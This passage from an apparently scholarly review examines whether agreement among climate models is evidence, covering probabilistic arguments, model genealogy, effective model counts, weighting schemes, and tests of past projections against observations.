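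The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that, unlike different instruments, different models of the same thing are often alternatives to one another and may even contradict each other. Dethier answers that contradictory assumptions can still lead to the same accurate results. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contradict each other but predict nearly the same orbits for most planets. The weight of agreement between models depends on how often their results are wrong together.

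He also rejects the objection that models provide no evidence because they provide no new data. Physicists trust a pendulum more when it swings through a small angle than a large one, and they base this on a model of the pendulum. If models could not support beliefs, many measurements would be unjustified too.

Dethier thinks philosophers have treated models unfairly by comparing weak cases of model agreement with Perrin's measurements. Two experiments that rely on the same doubtful thermometer are open to the same objection as two GCMs that use the same doubtful cloud formula. He still expects agreement among models to be weaker evidence than agreement among experiments in most real cases. As scientists learn more about a system, they find more ways to measure it, but they also find it harder to build a new model that fits everything they know. He also concedes that it is unclear what modellers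 gain by replacing one flawed treatment of clouds with another. His argument identifies what support from model agreement depends on, but it does not show that climate models provide much of that support.

### How similar the results are

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* (2024), uses a formula for partly dependent evidence from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Let h be a claim, such as that ECS lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and let e₁ and e₂ be the results of two models. The similarity of the results, given h, is

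S(h) = P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / [P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h)].

It equals 1 if the results are independent given h, and is greater than 1 if they tend to occur together. The joint likelihood ratio is then

P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / P(e₁ and e₂ | not h) = [S(h) / S(not h)] × r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two results taken separately.

Suppose each model gives an ECS in the range with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so that r₁ and r₂ are both 1.6. If the models are independent, S(h) and S(not h) are both 1 and the joint ratio is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. If the second model is a copy of the first, S(h) is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 and S(not h) is 0.5/0.25 = 2. The joint ratio is then (1.25/2) × 2.56 = 1.6, the same as for one model, so the copy doesn't change the support for the claim.

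Suppose the second model has a 50 percent chance of behaving like a copy and otherwise behaves independently. Both results fall in the range with probability 0.72 if the claim is true and 0.375 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 1.92. A scientist who began at 50 percent would reach 62 percent with the copy, 66 percent with the partly dependent model and 72 percent with the independent one.

The formula also shows that when models are dependent, a second agreeing model can reduce the support for a claim. Suppose the two models are independent if the claim is true but always give the same result as each other if it is false. The joint ratio is then 0.64/0.5 = 1.28, lower than the 1.6 from one model alone. If the models instead tended to match each other only when the claim is true, the second model would increase the support.

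Dethier gives two conditions that together guarantee agreeing results support a claim. Each model must do better than chance, meaning that its result is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The results must also be "weakly varied", meaning that S(not h)/S(h) is smaller than the product of the separate likelihood ratios. Even the copies meet this condition, because S(not h)/S(h) is 1.6 and the product is 2.56. The conditions therefore don't guarantee that the results together support the claim more than one result would. Rearranging the formula also shows that results are weakly varied exactly when their joint likelihood ratio is above 1, so anyone who doubts that the agreement supports the claim has the same reason to doubt that the results are weakly varied.

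Dethier uses another example to argue that the support can be large. In it, ten models agree, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the claim's falsity explains their agreement five times as well as its truth. The joint ratio is 1.5¹⁰/5, or about 12, which raises a scientist's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to over 90 percent. He calls the numbers highly arbitrary but, if anything, too pessimistic.

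That depends on how much the models share. With a penalty of 5, the ten models count as about six independent ones, since 1.5⁶ is about 11. If they counted as only two, the joint ratio would be 2.25, and the scientist would reach 69 percent. If all ten were copies of one model, the penalty would be about 38 and the joint ratio would be 1.5.

### Whether a shared error could undo the support

The omissions and shared simplifications that worry Parker bear on both of Dethier's conditions. Parker adds that when one model gets something wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too. Dethier accepts all this but says that such defects usually widen or shift a model's margin of error. If a simplified model gives an ECS of 3°C, the true value may be some way from 3°C, but the result is not normally a reason to expect a radically different value. A model would do worse than chance only if a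 result inside the range were evidence that the truth lies outside it.

In Dethier's example, this would happen if scientists knew that a model omitted a process that would add 3°C to ECS. A result of 2°C would then suggest a true value of 5°C, outside the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. He says regional climate modelling has similar cases, and cites a 2019 paper by Clemens Schwingshackl and colleagues, who found that regional models underestimated future warming because they left out plants' response to carbon dioxide. But he thinks nobody should assume such an extreme error without specific evidence, because modellers check their models thoroughly against available data.

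More often, scientists do not know whether the models share a serious error. Suppose that such an error would make every model give an ECS in the range, whatever the true value. Without the error, the models are independent, with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows the joint likelihood ratio when all the models agree.

| Number of agreeing models | No shared error | 20% chance of a shared error, whether or not the claim is true | 10% chance of a shared error if the claim is true, 50% if it is false |
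|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2.11 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 110 | 1.42 | 0.39 |

If the chance of a shared error is 20 percent whether or not the claim is true, each model still does better than chance, and agreement always gives some support. But the support is greatest when four models agree and falls as more are added. Without the error, ten models would all give an ECS in the range only about 11 percent of the time, even if the claim were true. Unanimity among ten models therefore suggests that the error is present, in which case their results provide no information about ECS.

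If the shared error is more likely when the claim is false, agreement among ten models is evidence against the claim, even though each model alone still does slightly better than chance. This is plausible, because a missing feedback large enough to matter could also push the true ECS outside the models' range. Dethier's argument therefore depends mainly on the models being weakly varied.

His evidence that they are comes from Knutti and colleagues, who found that the models' results tend to vary widely when their errors are large, so the models usually go wrong in different ways. Dethier argues that if they were much more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths, comparisons with observations would have revealed it. This is good evidence about quantities that scientists can check, but weaker evidence about ECS or rainfall in the 2080s, because a missing process may have little effect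 until the climate is much warmer.

Parker says only that the value of the models' results as evidence about long-term change is largely unknown. Dethier replies that a reasonable person may suspend judgement for that reason but does not have to. That seems right, and it means they disagree partly about how cautious to be.

### Simplifications that modellers never remove

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised a related objection in 2011. Modellers usually replace only some of a model's idealizations, the false assumptions that make it workable, so a result the models agree on may depend on one the modellers kept. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova added that the assumptions modellers do vary are often less independent than the modellers claim.

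Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, answer both points with an example from finance. In one model of a stock market, traders switch between groups with different attitudes, much as particles in a fluid change state. In another, their trading rules evolve by a process like natural selection. Both models reproduce patterns in real prices that are hard to explain with standard models of identical, rational traders, such as the tendency of large price changes to follow one another. Both also assume that every trader holds only one stock and one bond. Casini and Landes ask whether, despite this shared assumption, the models' agreement supports the hypothesis that differences between traders are necessary for these patterns.

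Casini and Landes prove that the probability of the hypothesis approaches 1 as more models reproduce the patterns, even if all the models share an assumption that never changes. The proof requires that the models represent the differences between traders in different ways, and that each success be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, whether or not the shared assumption is close to reality. The shared errors in the table violate the second requirement because they make the result certain whether or not the claim is true.

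A very small difference in probability satisfies the theorem but may be of little practical use. Suppose modellers know that the shared assumption is bad, and that a model containing it succeeds with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.94 if it is false. Each success multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by about 1.01, so they would need more than 200 successful models to raise those odds tenfold, several times the number of GCMs that Lloyd counted.

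Casini and Landes also describe cases in which another agreeing model lowers the support, as in the table, because it mainly shows that the shared assumption is producing the result. But keeping the same assumption sometimes gives more support than changing it. Suppose an assumption is equally likely to be good or bad. A model with a good assumption succeeds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. For a model with a bad assumption, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.15. Two successes give a joint likelihood ratio of about 6.0 if the models have separate assumptions and about 7.6 if they share one. The first success suggests that the assumption is good, so a second success with the same assumption is stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

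On their account, a model built to produce the right pattern whatever the truth provides almost no support, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same would be true of a GCM tuned so freely that it would have matched twentieth-century temperatures even if the greenhouse effect were much weaker.

Casini and Landes have shown that agreement among models can support a hypothesis even when an idealization remains. They do not estimate how much support it gives, and they found no simple rule for when varied assumptions help. To apply their account to the column-by-column treatment of convection in GCMs, scientists would have to judge how probable the models' agreement would be if that treatment were badly wrong. Parker doubts whether anyone can make that judgement well.

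### Yes-or-no questions and overlapping ranges

Dethier's own explanation for the limits of agreement relies on contrast classes, the sets of alternatives with which people compare claims. If a scientist asks whether ECS lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the only alternative is that it does not, and the two answers exclude each other. If every model gives a value in that range, their agreement can favour the first answer over the second.

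If the scientist instead asks which range ECS lies in, many of the possible answers overlap. Models whose results all lie between 2 and 4°C agree on the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C, but also on 1 to 5°C and even −100 to 100°C. Since the models agree on all of these ranges, agreement alone cannot be a reason to prefer one of them.

Scientists can distinguish the ranges by giving each a probability. The wider range is always at least as probable because it contains the narrower one, but evidence can shrink the difference. Suppose a scientist gives the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C a probability of 60 percent and the range from 1 to 5°C a probability of 80 percent. After seeing that the results cluster around 3°C, she raises these to 85 and 90 percent. The narrower range was three-quarters as probable as the wider one and is now about 94 percent as probable. This ratio rose because of where the results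 fell within the range, so recording only that the models agree would leave out relevant evidence.

Perrin knew roughly how far off each of his methods might be, so he could narrow Avogadro's number to the range of values that lay within the expected error of every result. Dethier thinks nobody understands GCMs well enough to give them error margins that are both well founded and narrow enough to be useful.

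The core claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface has only one alternative, that it does not. GCMs disagree on the size of the warming but agree that it occurs, so their agreement can favour the core claim. This agreement adds little for climate scientists, who already treat the claim as settled. Dethier suggests that it may be more useful to the public, who often ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether climate change is making hurricanes stronger or more frequent.

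The estimate of ECS is different. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that ECS was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, extremely unlikely to be below 1°C and very unlikely to be above 6°C. Its previous report had put the lower end of the likely range at 2°C. The models' values, from 2.1 to 4.7°C, were all above both lower limits, so the panel could not have used their agreement to choose between the two. Some of the values were below the upper limit of 4.5°C and some were above it. The panel based its range on several kinds of evidence.

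Dethier concludes that the main problem is the use of agreement to answer such questions, not the models themselves. This explains well why agreement has done little to narrow the estimate of ECS, but it does not answer all of Parker's doubts. She considers predictions such as that summers in a region will be at least 3°C warmer by the 2080s. Agreement could in principle favour such a prediction over its denial, but whether it does still depends on what errors the models share. Scientists could also divide the possible values of ECS into narrow ranges that do not overlap, but then the models would fall into different ranges and would no longer agree.

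### Treating an ensemble as a sample

Statistical methods can use the spread of model results, which a simple report of agreement leaves out. Climate scientists often apply these methods by treating an ensemble as a sample, although Parker objects that nobody drew the models at random. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, likewise say that covering the full range of uncertainty requires a representative sample of the ways the climate might behave, not just what Parker calls "a collection of best guesses".

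Dethier replies that random sampling is useful but not essential. Statistical reasoning needs a justified assumption about how the data relate to the quantity of interest, and random sampling is one way to justify it. His example is a physicist who uses a pendulum to measure the radius of the Earth. The time of each swing depends on gravity, and so on the distance to the Earth's centre, but variations in the crust's density and the physicist's own mistakes also affect the readings. The physicist can treat each reading as the true radius plus a random error, even though the readings were not drawn from a population, as long as the errors behave roughly as random errors would. If the readings came from places where the radius differs, the physicist would need a different assumption.

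In the same way, a climate scientist can treat each GCM's result as the true value plus two errors, one from that model's own simplifications and one that the models share, which averaging does not remove. Suppose the individual errors are typically about 0.6°C. In an average of ten models, they typically contribute an error of 0.6/√10, or about 0.19°C. If the shared error is typically 0.5°C, the total uncertainty is √(0.19² + 0.5²), or about 0.53°C. With 40 models it would still be 0.51°C, so adding models no longer makes the estimate look much more precise than it is.

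The figure of 0.5°C has to come from outside the ensemble, because an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from the differences between them. Dethier's main example is attribution, in which scientists estimate how much of the observed climate change humans have caused. This case is favourable because scientists can compare the models with observations, using statistical methods that allow for errors in both. Predictions about the 2080s cannot yet be compared with observations, so the statistical assumptions are harder to justify.

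Some philosophers treat each model as showing a climate that could occur, without saying how probable that climate is. In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023), Dethier argues that this view is poorly motivated, conflicts with successful scientific practice and cannot correct for known biases. For instance, if scientists know that a group of models runs half a degree too warm, they can lower a statistical estimate by half a degree, but a list of possibilities gives them no estimate to correct. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), Katzav rejects Dethier's criticisms and argues that the case against assigning probabilities survives recent improvements in the statistical methods. In *Whose Probabilities?* (2010), Parker had defended a middle position on turning ensemble results into probabilities.

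Dethier seems right that the lack of random sampling does not rule out statistics, but the size of the shared error remains a matter of judgement. Scientists who cannot settle on one figure could calculate the uncertainty for several. In the example with ten models, a typical shared error of 0.3°C gives an uncertainty of about 0.36°C, while one of 1°C gives about 1.02°C. Readers would learn more from both results than from a list of possibilities, and they would see how much the answer depends on an error that nobody has measured.

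## How independent climate models are

Scientists can measure the errors that climate models share about recent decades by comparing the models' output with observations, though they cannot yet do this for the 2080s. They can also trace which models descend from the same code. Both kinds of study suggest that an ensemble of several dozen models provides only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent models.

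### Where the dependence comes from

Modelling groups copy from one another openly. A GCM has separable parts, such as an atmosphere, an ocean and a radiation scheme. A group that wants a new model often starts from an existing one and changes some of its parts. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, point out that the modified model gets a new name, so users may assume it is independent. The New Zealand Earth System Model, for example, shares its development with British models.

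Groups that write their own code can still use the same formulas, because they take parameterizations from the same published papers. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, add that research groups check their models against the same data and share ideas about how to represent a process. Modellers also train in the same small field, which may give them similar views about what a model can safely leave out.

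Tuning can also make models less independent. If two groups adjust their cloud formulas to match the same satellite record, any error in that record affects both models. Tuning can also make models agree about the past for different reasons, as the 11 models in Kiehl's study did.

All GCMs also face similar limits on computing power. Balaji and colleagues put the typical cell width of a current GCM at 50 kilometres or less, compared with 500 in one of Manabe's early models. But turbulence passes energy from large eddies to smaller ones all the way down to the scale of molecules, with no gap between scales that would give the grid a natural limit. Computing power therefore sets the cell width, which is similar for most groups. At that width, most groups have to parameterize storm clouds, even if the rest of their code is very different.

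### Family trees

Researchers can identify related models by comparing their output. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) compared how surface temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in control simulations, which have no added greenhouse gases, and grouped the models by similarity. Although the method used only the output, it grouped together models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of the same model.

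In a second paper called *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) examined the next generation of models. It matched observations better and no longer included the poorest of the older models. But most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors, so agreement between the two generations was not independent. Abramowitz and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Julien Boé, who found that two models' results were measurably closer if they shared even one component, whether atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice.

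Two models can produce similar output without a shared origin, simply because both are right. Models that do share an origin can't always be identified from their output either. In an experiment cited by Kuma and colleagues, Remmers and colleagues built a set of water-flow models from known parts and tried to work out their family tree from the output alone, but could not recover the complete tree.

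Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models using published papers, archive records, modelling centres' websites and similar documents. Of these models, 114 had taken part in the last three phases of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6). They concentrated on the code for atmospheric physics, because clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. Their 2022 draft sorts the models into 14 families, but the published version has 12, according to *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023).

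The three largest families in CMIP6 descend from an American community model, a European weather-forecasting model and the British Hadley Centre's atmosphere model. Kuma and colleagues, who count each configuration or resolution of a model as a separate run, found that these families supplied about 70 percent of the runs in CMIP6, up from about 50 percent for the three largest families in CMIP3. They explain the growth partly by access, since the American code is public and the European code is widely licensed, while models whose code is private have few descendants. A family can therefore be large for reasons that have little to do with its models' accuracy.

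Ancestry also affects important results such as climate sensitivity. The six Hadley Centre descendants that Kuma and colleagues compared in CMIP6 all had above-average climate sensitivities and cloud feedbacks that added more warming than average. Most of their agreement on a high sensitivity may come from a single treatment of clouds. In another family, all five models had below-average sensitivities.

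But the 17 descendants of the American model varied widely, and the 14 descendants of the European model were spread fairly evenly around the average. Two models can share an ancestor and still differ as much as unrelated models do, so counting families gives only a rough idea of how many independent models there are.

### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would carry as much information as the existing ones. A simple case shows how quickly this number levels off as models are added. Suppose each of n models has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation ρ. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they are identical.

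When someone adds up the n errors, the variance of the total is nσ² from the separate errors plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one model with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number.

| Actual number of models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
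|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ of 0.3, thirty models count as about three independent ones. If each model is typically off by 1°C, their average is typically off by about 0.57°C, compared with 0.18°C for thirty independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3. In the earlier example, with individual errors of 0.6°C and a shared error of 0.5°C, the correlation is about 0.41, so an ensemble of any size would count as at most about 2.4 independent models.

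Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit estimate for a real ensemble. They compared simulations of 1979 to 1999 from 24 CMIP3 models with observations of 35 quantities, including air temperature, cloud, rainfall, wind and ocean salinity. They then mapped the errors for each model and quantity.

The models' error maps looked alike. For winter precipitation, their correlation with the ensemble's average error pattern ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical. Pennell and Reichler then removed this common pattern from every map to test whether the models were independent in other respects. The 24 models still counted as only about 7.5 independent models by one method and about 9 by another. With the common pattern left in, the first method gave only three or four. The second method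 largely removes the common pattern anyway, so it could not show the difference.

Near-copies explain little of the overlap among climate models. Pennell and Reichler found strong correlations between models from the same centre or with shared code, but dropping six of these models raised the effective number of independent models by less than 10 percent. Most of the overlap was common to the whole ensemble. They estimated that one more model of the same sort would add 1 to 1.5 percent to the information in the ensemble, compared with about 4 percent if it were independent.

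An ensemble's effective number of models also depends on the quantity examined. Individually, the 35 quantities gave effective numbers from about 3 to about 15. The numbers were lowest for smooth, large-scale fields such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and higher for patchy ones such as rainfall.

The figure of three or four may be too high for anyone who wants to average the models. The formula behind it measures how many distinct patterns of error the ensemble contains, and it becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²) when all pairs of models have the same correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 24 models count as about 3.6 on this formula but only about 1.9 on the formula for averages, which does not square the correlation. Squaring also means that negative correlations lower the count as much as positive ones, although errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average. The figures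 of 7.5 and 9 therefore describe how varied the errors are once the common error is removed, not how well an average would perform.

### Newer generations of models

More climate models are available now than in 2010. Balaji and colleagues counted 114 from 44 institutions. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 84 from at least 43. But Merrifield (2022) warns that CMIP6 contains similar models under different names.

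The family sizes in Kuma and colleagues' draft allow a crude estimate for CMIP6. The three largest families had 32, 27 and 12 runs out of roughly 100. If all the runs in a family had the same error and different families had unrelated errors, an average over all the runs would be about as informative as an average over five independent models, because the two largest families would dominate it. In reality, runs within a family differ, which would raise the figure, but different families also share errors, which would lower it. The larger archive may therefore not have made agreement much more informative than it was in CMIP3.

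### Weighting and selecting models

Scientists usually give every model equal weight, a practice called model democracy. Some instead weight models by how well they match observations, how different they are from the others, or both. Others keep only one model from each institution or family.

Kuma and colleagues tested several such schemes on estimates of climate sensitivity. The average rose from 3.30°C in CMIP5 to 3.78°C in CMIP6, which seemed to show that the science had moved towards greater warming. When they gave each founding model equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants, branch by branch, the gap between the generations shrank from 0.47 to 0.06°C. On this reading, much of the apparent increase arose because high-sensitivity models had many close relatives in CMIP6.

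This result doesn't prove that the weights are right. The two generations of models could really differ, since modellers had revised their cloud schemes in between. The same weights also widened the gap between the generations in the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Giving each institution or country equal weight made the two generations' feedbacks less alike, perhaps because institutions in different countries use the same code.

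Weighting models by accuracy alone can make the results worse. Abramowitz and colleagues report a finding by Nadja Herger and colleagues that choosing the models with the best record, without regard to dependence, can give a worse average than choosing at random. The best models may be closely related and share the same faults. Kuma and colleagues describe a comparison by Ned Haughton and colleagues in which weighting by performance improved the average but gave a worse estimate of the spread, while weighting by independence improved both. But weighting by independence has drawbacks too. It gives less weight to a model that many groups copied because it was good, and more weight to an unusual model merely because it differs from the rest.

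The choice of weighting scheme has only a modest effect on the broad results. In Kuma and colleagues' tests, it changed the average climate sensitivity by up to about 0.3°C, while individual CMIP6 models typically lay about 1°C from the average. Reifen and Toumi's *Climate projections* (2009) found no evidence that any subset of the models studied predicted significantly better than the full set. Weighting also cannot remove an error that every model family shares.

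### Harmless and harmful sharing

Some of this overlap is no reason for doubt. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that where observations firmly establish how a process works, models should represent it in the same way. Adding a model with different laws of motion would not make an ensemble more trustworthy. Independence is valuable where the evidence allows several ways of representing a process, as it does for clouds.

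The formula for the effective number preserves this distinction because ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, not their results. If two models share a correct calculation of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, that calculation doesn't give them a shared error. A measure based on similar output or shared code would still count it as dependence. Pennell and Reichler avoided this problem by comparing errors, but they could do so only for the present climate.

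To tell harmless sharing from harmful sharing, modellers need to know which parts of a model produce a given result. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, say that scientists sometimes attribute agreement among models to the equations and inputs they share, and can often trace a model's error to a particular parameterization. Winsberg and a fellow philosopher, Johannes Lenhard, however, have argued that nobody can say how much each part of a GCM contributes, because the parts interact so closely and modellers have patched them together over so many years.

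In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin answers with cases in which modellers did find the cause of an error. When new emissions data made one American model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to how it formed clouds around aerosols. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the clouds acted together with everything else in the model, but the developers had still learned which part of the model to examine. They needed all those runs even though they knew the model well, and O'Loughlin accepts that the task is harder when dozens of models from different centres disagree.

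The models' dependence on one another does little to weaken the core claim that added carbon dioxide warms the surface, because that claim rests mostly on the tested physics of radiation. Regional rainfall forecasts are more vulnerable. They depend on how models represent convection, clouds, the land surface and the ocean, and a fault in a widely copied scheme for any of these could affect most of the models.

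Errors in simulating today's climate are also an imperfect guide to which shared errors affect predictions. If every model makes a region 2°C too warm both now and in the 2080s, the error cancels when scientists subtract one temperature from the other to calculate the warming. Pennell and Reichler's count would then be too low. But if the models all lack a process that matters only in a warmer climate, the error maps for 1979 to 1999 would not show it. The models could then look more independent than they are in predicting that warmer climate, and nobody would find out until the climate had changed enough for observations to reveal the problem, as they have begun to do in the tropical Pacific.

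## How claims that models agreed on have fared against observations

Modellers have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so scientists can now compare the oldest projections with decades of later measurements. Nobody could have tuned the models behind those projections to match these measurements.

### Global temperature

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

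A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers guessed wrongly how much gas people would emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heating. They expressed this as an implied transient climate response (TCR), the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles, before the oceans have caught up:

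implied TCR = F × ΔT/ΔF.

Here F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide (3.7 watts per square metre), ΔT is the warming over the projection period, and ΔF is the increase in human-caused heating. If that heating rises by 1 watt per square metre and the surface warms by 0.5°C, the implied TCR is 1.85°C.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, while four showed too much warming and three too little. On implied TCR, 14 of the 17 were consistent. One projection from 1970 was consistent on temperature but not on implied TCR, so nine were consistent on both.

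The best-known failure on temperature is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54 percent. Heating rose 27 percent faster in the scenario than it did in reality, mainly because they overestimated methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as refrigerants). The model still warmed by roughly a fifth too much for the heating it received (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of that excess arises because the model figures use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which makes the models look about 7 percent too warm. The rest is within the uncertainty of the observations.

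It is debatable how much error the correction should discount. The economist McKitrick (2020), who examined the analysis on a climate blog, points out that emissions forecasts come from outside a climate model, but a submodel turns the emissions into concentrations and then into heating. Correcting for heating therefore also removes any errors from that submodel. The count of 10 shows whether the published temperatures were right, while the count of 14 is the better guide to whether the models responded correctly to heating.

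Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s did not include the time the oceans take to warm, so their temperatures responded too strongly to heating. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, so the heating was too weak. These errors offset each other, and the projected temperatures were about right.

The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Three came from Hansen's 1988 model run under different emissions scenarios, and many of the early energy balance models took their climate sensitivity from Manabe's models or similar ones. Projections compared with only a short record of observations pass easily, because natural variation makes the observed trend uncertain.

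Even so, the models did much better than a forecast of no change. Hausfather and colleagues gave the projections an average skill score of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no warming. This strongly supports the claim that added greenhouse gases warm the surface, especially since many scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. It is weaker evidence about climate sensitivity, because a model that warmed a fifth too much for its heating still counted as consistent.

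### The stratosphere and the Arctic

GCMs old and new agree that the greenhouse pattern of warming includes cooling in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where extra carbon dioxide helps the air radiate heat away. Observations now show this cooling, according to *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, a review by Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025). Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, so carbon dioxide did not cause all of the cooling.

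Models from the 1970s and 1980s also predicted that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the planet, as it has. Simpson and colleagues rate the models' simulation of Arctic warming since satellite records began as a success, because the observed warming falls within the range of the model runs. They rate the simulated ratio of Arctic to global warming as only a partial success, since models may underestimate it. Natural variation has probably increased the observed ratio in recent decades, which makes the size of any error hard to judge.

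The match between models and observations is less reassuring for Arctic sea ice. An earlier generation of models could reproduce the observed decline, but Erica Rosenblum and Ian Eisenman found that only the runs with too much global warming did so. A modeller who looked only at the ice would have counted those runs as successes. The match therefore gives little reason to trust how much ice the models lose for a given amount of warming, although a correct model could still have missed the decline if natural variation helped to melt the real ice.

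### The tropical upper troposphere

The troposphere is the layer of air between the surface and the stratosphere. Models agree that its upper part should warm more than the surface in the tropics. A simple calculation shows why. If a kilogram of air at 27°C and 80 percent relative humidity warms by 1°C and its relative humidity stays the same, it holds about 1 gram more water vapour. When the air rises and that extra vapour condenses, it releases about 2.5 kilojoules, enough to warm the kilogram by another 2.5°C. Real air warms by less than this because it mixes with drier air as it rises, but it should still warm more than the surface.

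Early satellite and balloon records showed much less warming in the troposphere than thermometers showed at the surface. The discrepancy lasted for years, and critics cited it as evidence against the models.

However, satellites measure air temperature only indirectly, by detecting microwaves that oxygen emits, and scientists have to combine readings from a series of satellites whose orbits change. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites were slowly losing height, which had produced a false cooling. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that a correction for changes in the time of day of the readings had the wrong sign in the tropics. The balloon records also showed a false cooling, because sunlight had heated the older sensors and newer ones were better shielded.

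As the records improved, they showed substantial warming of the troposphere, with more warming in the tropical upper troposphere than at the surface. In this dispute the models were right about the direction of the change, and the first measurements were misleading.

The gap has not closed completely. Simpson and colleagues report that satellite and balloon records still tend to show less tropical warming than most model runs. The records also tend to show less warming than the observed surface warming would suggest, so the models' surface temperatures can't fully explain the gap. A recent revision widened the gap again, because the dataset that had shown the most warming, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, now shows much less. The size of that revision also shows how uncertain the records remain.

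Simpson and colleagues think several causes probably act together. Natural variation may have held down the real warming, modellers may have used slightly wrong heating inputs, and some models' climate sensitivity is too high. The observations probably still contain errors. Models also simulate warming in the wrong parts of the tropical ocean, and the air above magnifies the effect. If the air aloft warms twice as much as the surface, a surface trend that is 0.05°C per decade too high becomes a trend aloft that is 0.1°C per decade too high.

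The remaining gap matters more for how much warming occurs than for what causes it, because any warming of the tropical surface should be amplified higher up, whether greenhouse gases or the sun produced it.

### The tropical Pacific

Along the equator, the western Pacific is much warmer than the eastern Pacific, where winds draw up cold water. In most GCM simulations, greenhouse gases have by now reduced this contrast by warming the east more than the west. The observed contrast has instead grown since 1979, because the west has warmed while parts of the east have cooled slightly.

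Simpson and colleagues examined the trend in the contrast from 1979 to 2023 in 495 model runs. Only one run had a trend as large as the average of the observational estimates they used, and only 20 exceeded the lowest of those estimates. The mismatch matters in practice because the contrast affects tropical storms and rainfall in places as distant as East Africa and the American Southwest.

One explanation is natural variability. The Pacific swings between patterns of warmth over decades, and the real ocean has followed only one of many possible paths. If it took an unusual one, the models could be right about the effect of greenhouse gases and still miss the trend. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* (2024) supports this explanation. A few model runs reproduced the observed trend in the eastern tropical Pacific from 1970 to 2022, and runs of a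 single model that differed only in their starting conditions covered much of the spread among all the models. But the paper tested how much a wide region in the east had warmed, which is easier for models to match than the contrast between east and west.

Other work counts against natural variability as the whole explanation. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, found that only about 5 percent of simulations matched the observed strengthening, even after allowing for the possibility that models produce extreme natural swings too rarely. If the mismatch were only a natural swing, it should shrink as the record gets longer. Richard Seager, who documented it with two colleagues in *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific Ocean* (2022), told Aronsohn (2025), in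 *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*, that it had instead grown over 27 years.

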